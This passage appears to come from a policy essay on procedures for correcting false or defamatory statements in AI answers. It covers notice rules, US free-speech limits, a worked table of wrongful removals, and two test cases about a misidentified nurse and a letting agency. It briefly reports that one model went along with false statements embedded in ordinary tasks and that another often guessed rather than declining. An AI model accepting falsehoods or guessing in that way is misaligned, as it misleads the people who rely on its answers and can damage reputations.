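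Laidlaw and Hilary Young also designed a notice procedure, and Gratton (2019) sets out its steps in *Defamation Law in the Internet Age*. The platform forwards the complaint to the author without judging it. If the author responds within two days, the post stays up; otherwise, the platform removes it. A platform that skips these steps pays a fine but is not liable for defamation. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Defamation Law in the Internet Age* (2020) recommended similar duties. The Commission also wanted to encourage out-of-court settlement of online disputes between individuals and to give courts more power to order temporary removals in limited circumstances.

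An AI answer has no author who could respond within two days, so copying this rule would remove every disputed statement. The fine is the useful part because it can apply whenever a provider fails to check a statement, even if the statement turns out to be true. Defamation liability punishes a provider only when it leaves a false statement up.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, opposes new statutes aimed at particular technologies. He argues that legislators regularly overreact to inventions, that large companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, and that courts can apply existing law to AI. Large companies' influence is a danger here, because Google could easily pay for a department of reviewers and a start-up could not. But the existing law has been slow, and no American claimant has yet won a reported judgment over an AI answer. A statute that only sets deadlines and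 specifies who decides would also become outdated more slowly than one that prescribes how companies build their systems.

### Compulsory correction in the United States

An American law could probably not order providers to publish corrections. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised, because the government may not dictate what a newspaper prints. Courts have not settled whether AI answers have the same protection. Binns and Edwards note that some American courts have given search results a degree of constitutional protection as speech. They find it hard to justify protecting automated text as speech while denying that it can damage a reputation.

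Seltzer considers copyright takedowns a form of censorship by proxy, because the law gives hosts a strong incentive to delete material before a judge has looked at it. A fast procedure for AI answers backed by fines would invite the same objection, especially if the reviewer worked for the government.

Credit reporting is an American precedent for a milder remedy. If an investigation does not settle a dispute, the person can add a statement to their file, which the credit bureau may limit to 100 words, and later reports must mention the dispute. In 1985 the Supreme Court gave a false credit report less protection than it gives speech on public issues. An AI answer to an employer about a job applicant resembles a credit report, while an answer about a mayor is closer to a newspaper article. A law would have a better chance of surviving in court if it covered only private individuals and let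 the provider choose between correcting a statement, attributing it to its source and dropping it.

Providers could avoid much of the constitutional problem by joining voluntarily, since the UDRP also rests on contracts. They might agree in return for a legal advantage, such as not having to pay damages if they followed the reviewer's decision. They would have a further reason to join under Volokh's argument that a company is at fault when it ignores a specific complaint. Seltzer's objection would still apply, because it concerns incentives as well as orders.

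### How many true statements would disappear?

Making complaints easier to file can increase wrongful removals even if reviewers are as accurate as before. Suppose a provider receives 1,000 complaints, 700 about false statements and 300 about true ones. If it accepts them all, it removes 300 true statements. If reviewers instead reject 80% of the complaints about true statements and mistakenly reject 10% of those about false ones, they remove 630 false statements and 60 true ones, so 9% of the 690 removals are wrongful. If easier filing triples the number of complaints about true statements to 900, the same reviewers remove 180 true statements, and 22% of the 810 removals are wrongful. To get back to 60 wrongful removals, they would have to reject 93% of the complaints about true statements.

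The last two rows of the table each add a safeguard to the version with easy filing. The opponent defeats half of the wrong complaints that the reviewers would have accepted and none of the right ones. The deposit deters two thirds of the wrong complaints but also a tenth of the right ones.

| Procedure | Wrong complaints filed | Wrongful removals | Share of all removals | False statements left up |
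|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 300 | 300 | 30% | 0 |
| Review | 300 | 60 | 9% | 70 |
| Review with easy filing | 900 | 180 | 22% | 70 |
| Easy filing and an opponent | 900 | 90 | 13% | 70 |
| Easy filing and a deposit | 300 | 60 | 10% | 133 |

In this example the deposit prevents more wrongful removals than the opponent does, but it leaves false statements about 63 more people uncorrected because they never file. Exempting people with low incomes would help some of them. Which safeguard is better depends on how many people a deposit deters, and nobody has measured this for AI complaints.

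A procedure could measure its reviewers' error rates by mixing real complaints with test complaints whose correct outcomes the organisers already know. Volunteers could supply certified records for the test complaints. If reviewers accepted 40 of 200 test complaints that should have been rejected, their true error rate on such complaints would probably lie between 15% and 26%. Domain name panels see only real cases, which is one reason nobody knows how often they are wrong.

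### Two complaints, step by step

These rules could fit into a procedure that settles easy cases within days and sends only the difficult ones to an outsider:

| Stage | When | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Source check | Within 3 working days | The provider |
| Temporary label or limit | Until the outside decision, for at most 30 days | The provider |
| Outside decision | Within 30 days | A randomly assigned reviewer, after hearing the cited publisher and any opponent |
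| Test for recurrence | A week after the fix, and with each new model | The provider, which sends the results to the reviewer |
| Court | At any time | The complainant, the provider or the cited publisher |

The temporary measure during a dispute would depend on the statement's source. If the provider cannot name a source, it suspends the statement at once. If a court or newspaper has published the claim, the statement stays up with a note that the complainant disputes it. The time limit matters because delay would otherwise help a complainant who only wants to hide a true statement during a job application.

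Suppose a hospital reads in an AI search summary that a nurse applying for a job lost her licence for stealing morphine. The nurse who lost her licence is a different person with the same name. The applicant sends the provider the hospital's screenshot and her registration number. The provider opens the disciplinary decision cited in the summary, sees a different registration number and corrects the answer within three days. It should not block the name, because hospitals need to know about the other nurse. It then asks the AI varied questions about both women to check whether the false claim has come back.

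If the guilty nurse sends the same complaint, the provider could save itself trouble by accepting it, but would risk a fine because the auditor could compare her registration number with the cited decision. If she says the decision is wrong, the provider adds a note while the outside reviewer asks the nursing regulator. The regulator confirms the decision, the provider removes the note, and she loses her deposit if she knew her complaint was false.

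The case becomes harder if the summary relies on a newspaper report that gives only a name and a town. The reviewer would have to work out which of the two women the report describes, and it would be worth paying someone to argue against the complaint, since patients could be at risk. The complainant may also have a different valid complaint if the ban has ended and the answer omits this. The provider should then add the missing fact and leave the rest unchanged.

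The other test case is a letting agency that an AI summary describes as known for keeping tenants' deposits, citing eleven online reviews and an article in a local newspaper. The agency says that it only made deductions for damage. No register can settle within a month whether the agency kept deposits unfairly. But the source check can establish that the reviews make the accusation, that the newspaper reported three complaints together with the agency's denial, and that "known for" goes further than either source. The provider can rewrite the summary to say who made the accusation and that the agency denies it.

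If the agency is still dissatisfied, the outside reviewer decides only whether the new wording reports the sources fairly. To prove that the reviews are lies, the agency has to go to court. This would seem unfair to an honest agency with a group of malicious former tenants, since it would have to live with the summary until a court decided. But if a month-long procedure could ban the accusation, every bad agency could use it to ban accusations too.

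Attributing the accusation still leaves the provider with a legal problem, because in English law, as Binns and Edwards explain, anyone who repeats a libel is in principle as responsible as its original author. A provider that wrote "according to eleven reviews" could still lose a defamation case, so it would prefer to delete the sentence. The procedure would therefore have to protect providers from damages while they follow the reviewer's decision. Lemley's trademark model, which allows orders but no damages, would fit well. The protection should end once a court finds the accusation false.

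### Could an AI system check the facts?

An AI system could do much of the source check, which mostly means comparing an answer with the pages it cites to see whether they concern the same person. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.1 corrected nearly all the false statements it was shown on their own, but went along with most of them when they appeared inside an ordinary task. The AI reviewer should therefore receive only the disputed sentence and its sources, not the complainant's ten-page letter.

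The choice of model also matters. A model that declines when it cannot tell is much more useful as a reviewer, since the case can then go to a person. In the Artificial Analysis tests, Gemini 4 Argon rarely guessed when it could not answer correctly, while GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more than half the time. Those tests covered general knowledge, but a dispute about a little-known nurse or builder is harder because there is less to check against. The test complaints with known outcomes would show how much harder.

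When reviewing an answer, a provider's own model might also repeat the false association that produced it, so another company's model should do the checking. That model should have to link every finding to a document that a person can open. Otherwise, its findings would be no better as evidence than the audience figure that Google's AI gave Robby Starbuck, which he still has to prove in court.

AI could make it affordable to assign an opponent to every case. An AI system could search court records and news archives for evidence that the disputed statement is true, and pass anything it finds to the human reviewer. This would also cover complaints that a provider accepts at once, which nobody else would look at.

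Complainants will have AI tools too, and an AI system can produce a convincing court certificate as easily as a convincing letter. A human or AI reviewer who only reads the certificate may not be able to tell that it is forged. Someone has to confirm it with the court named on it, and a slow reply may make the procedure miss its deadline.
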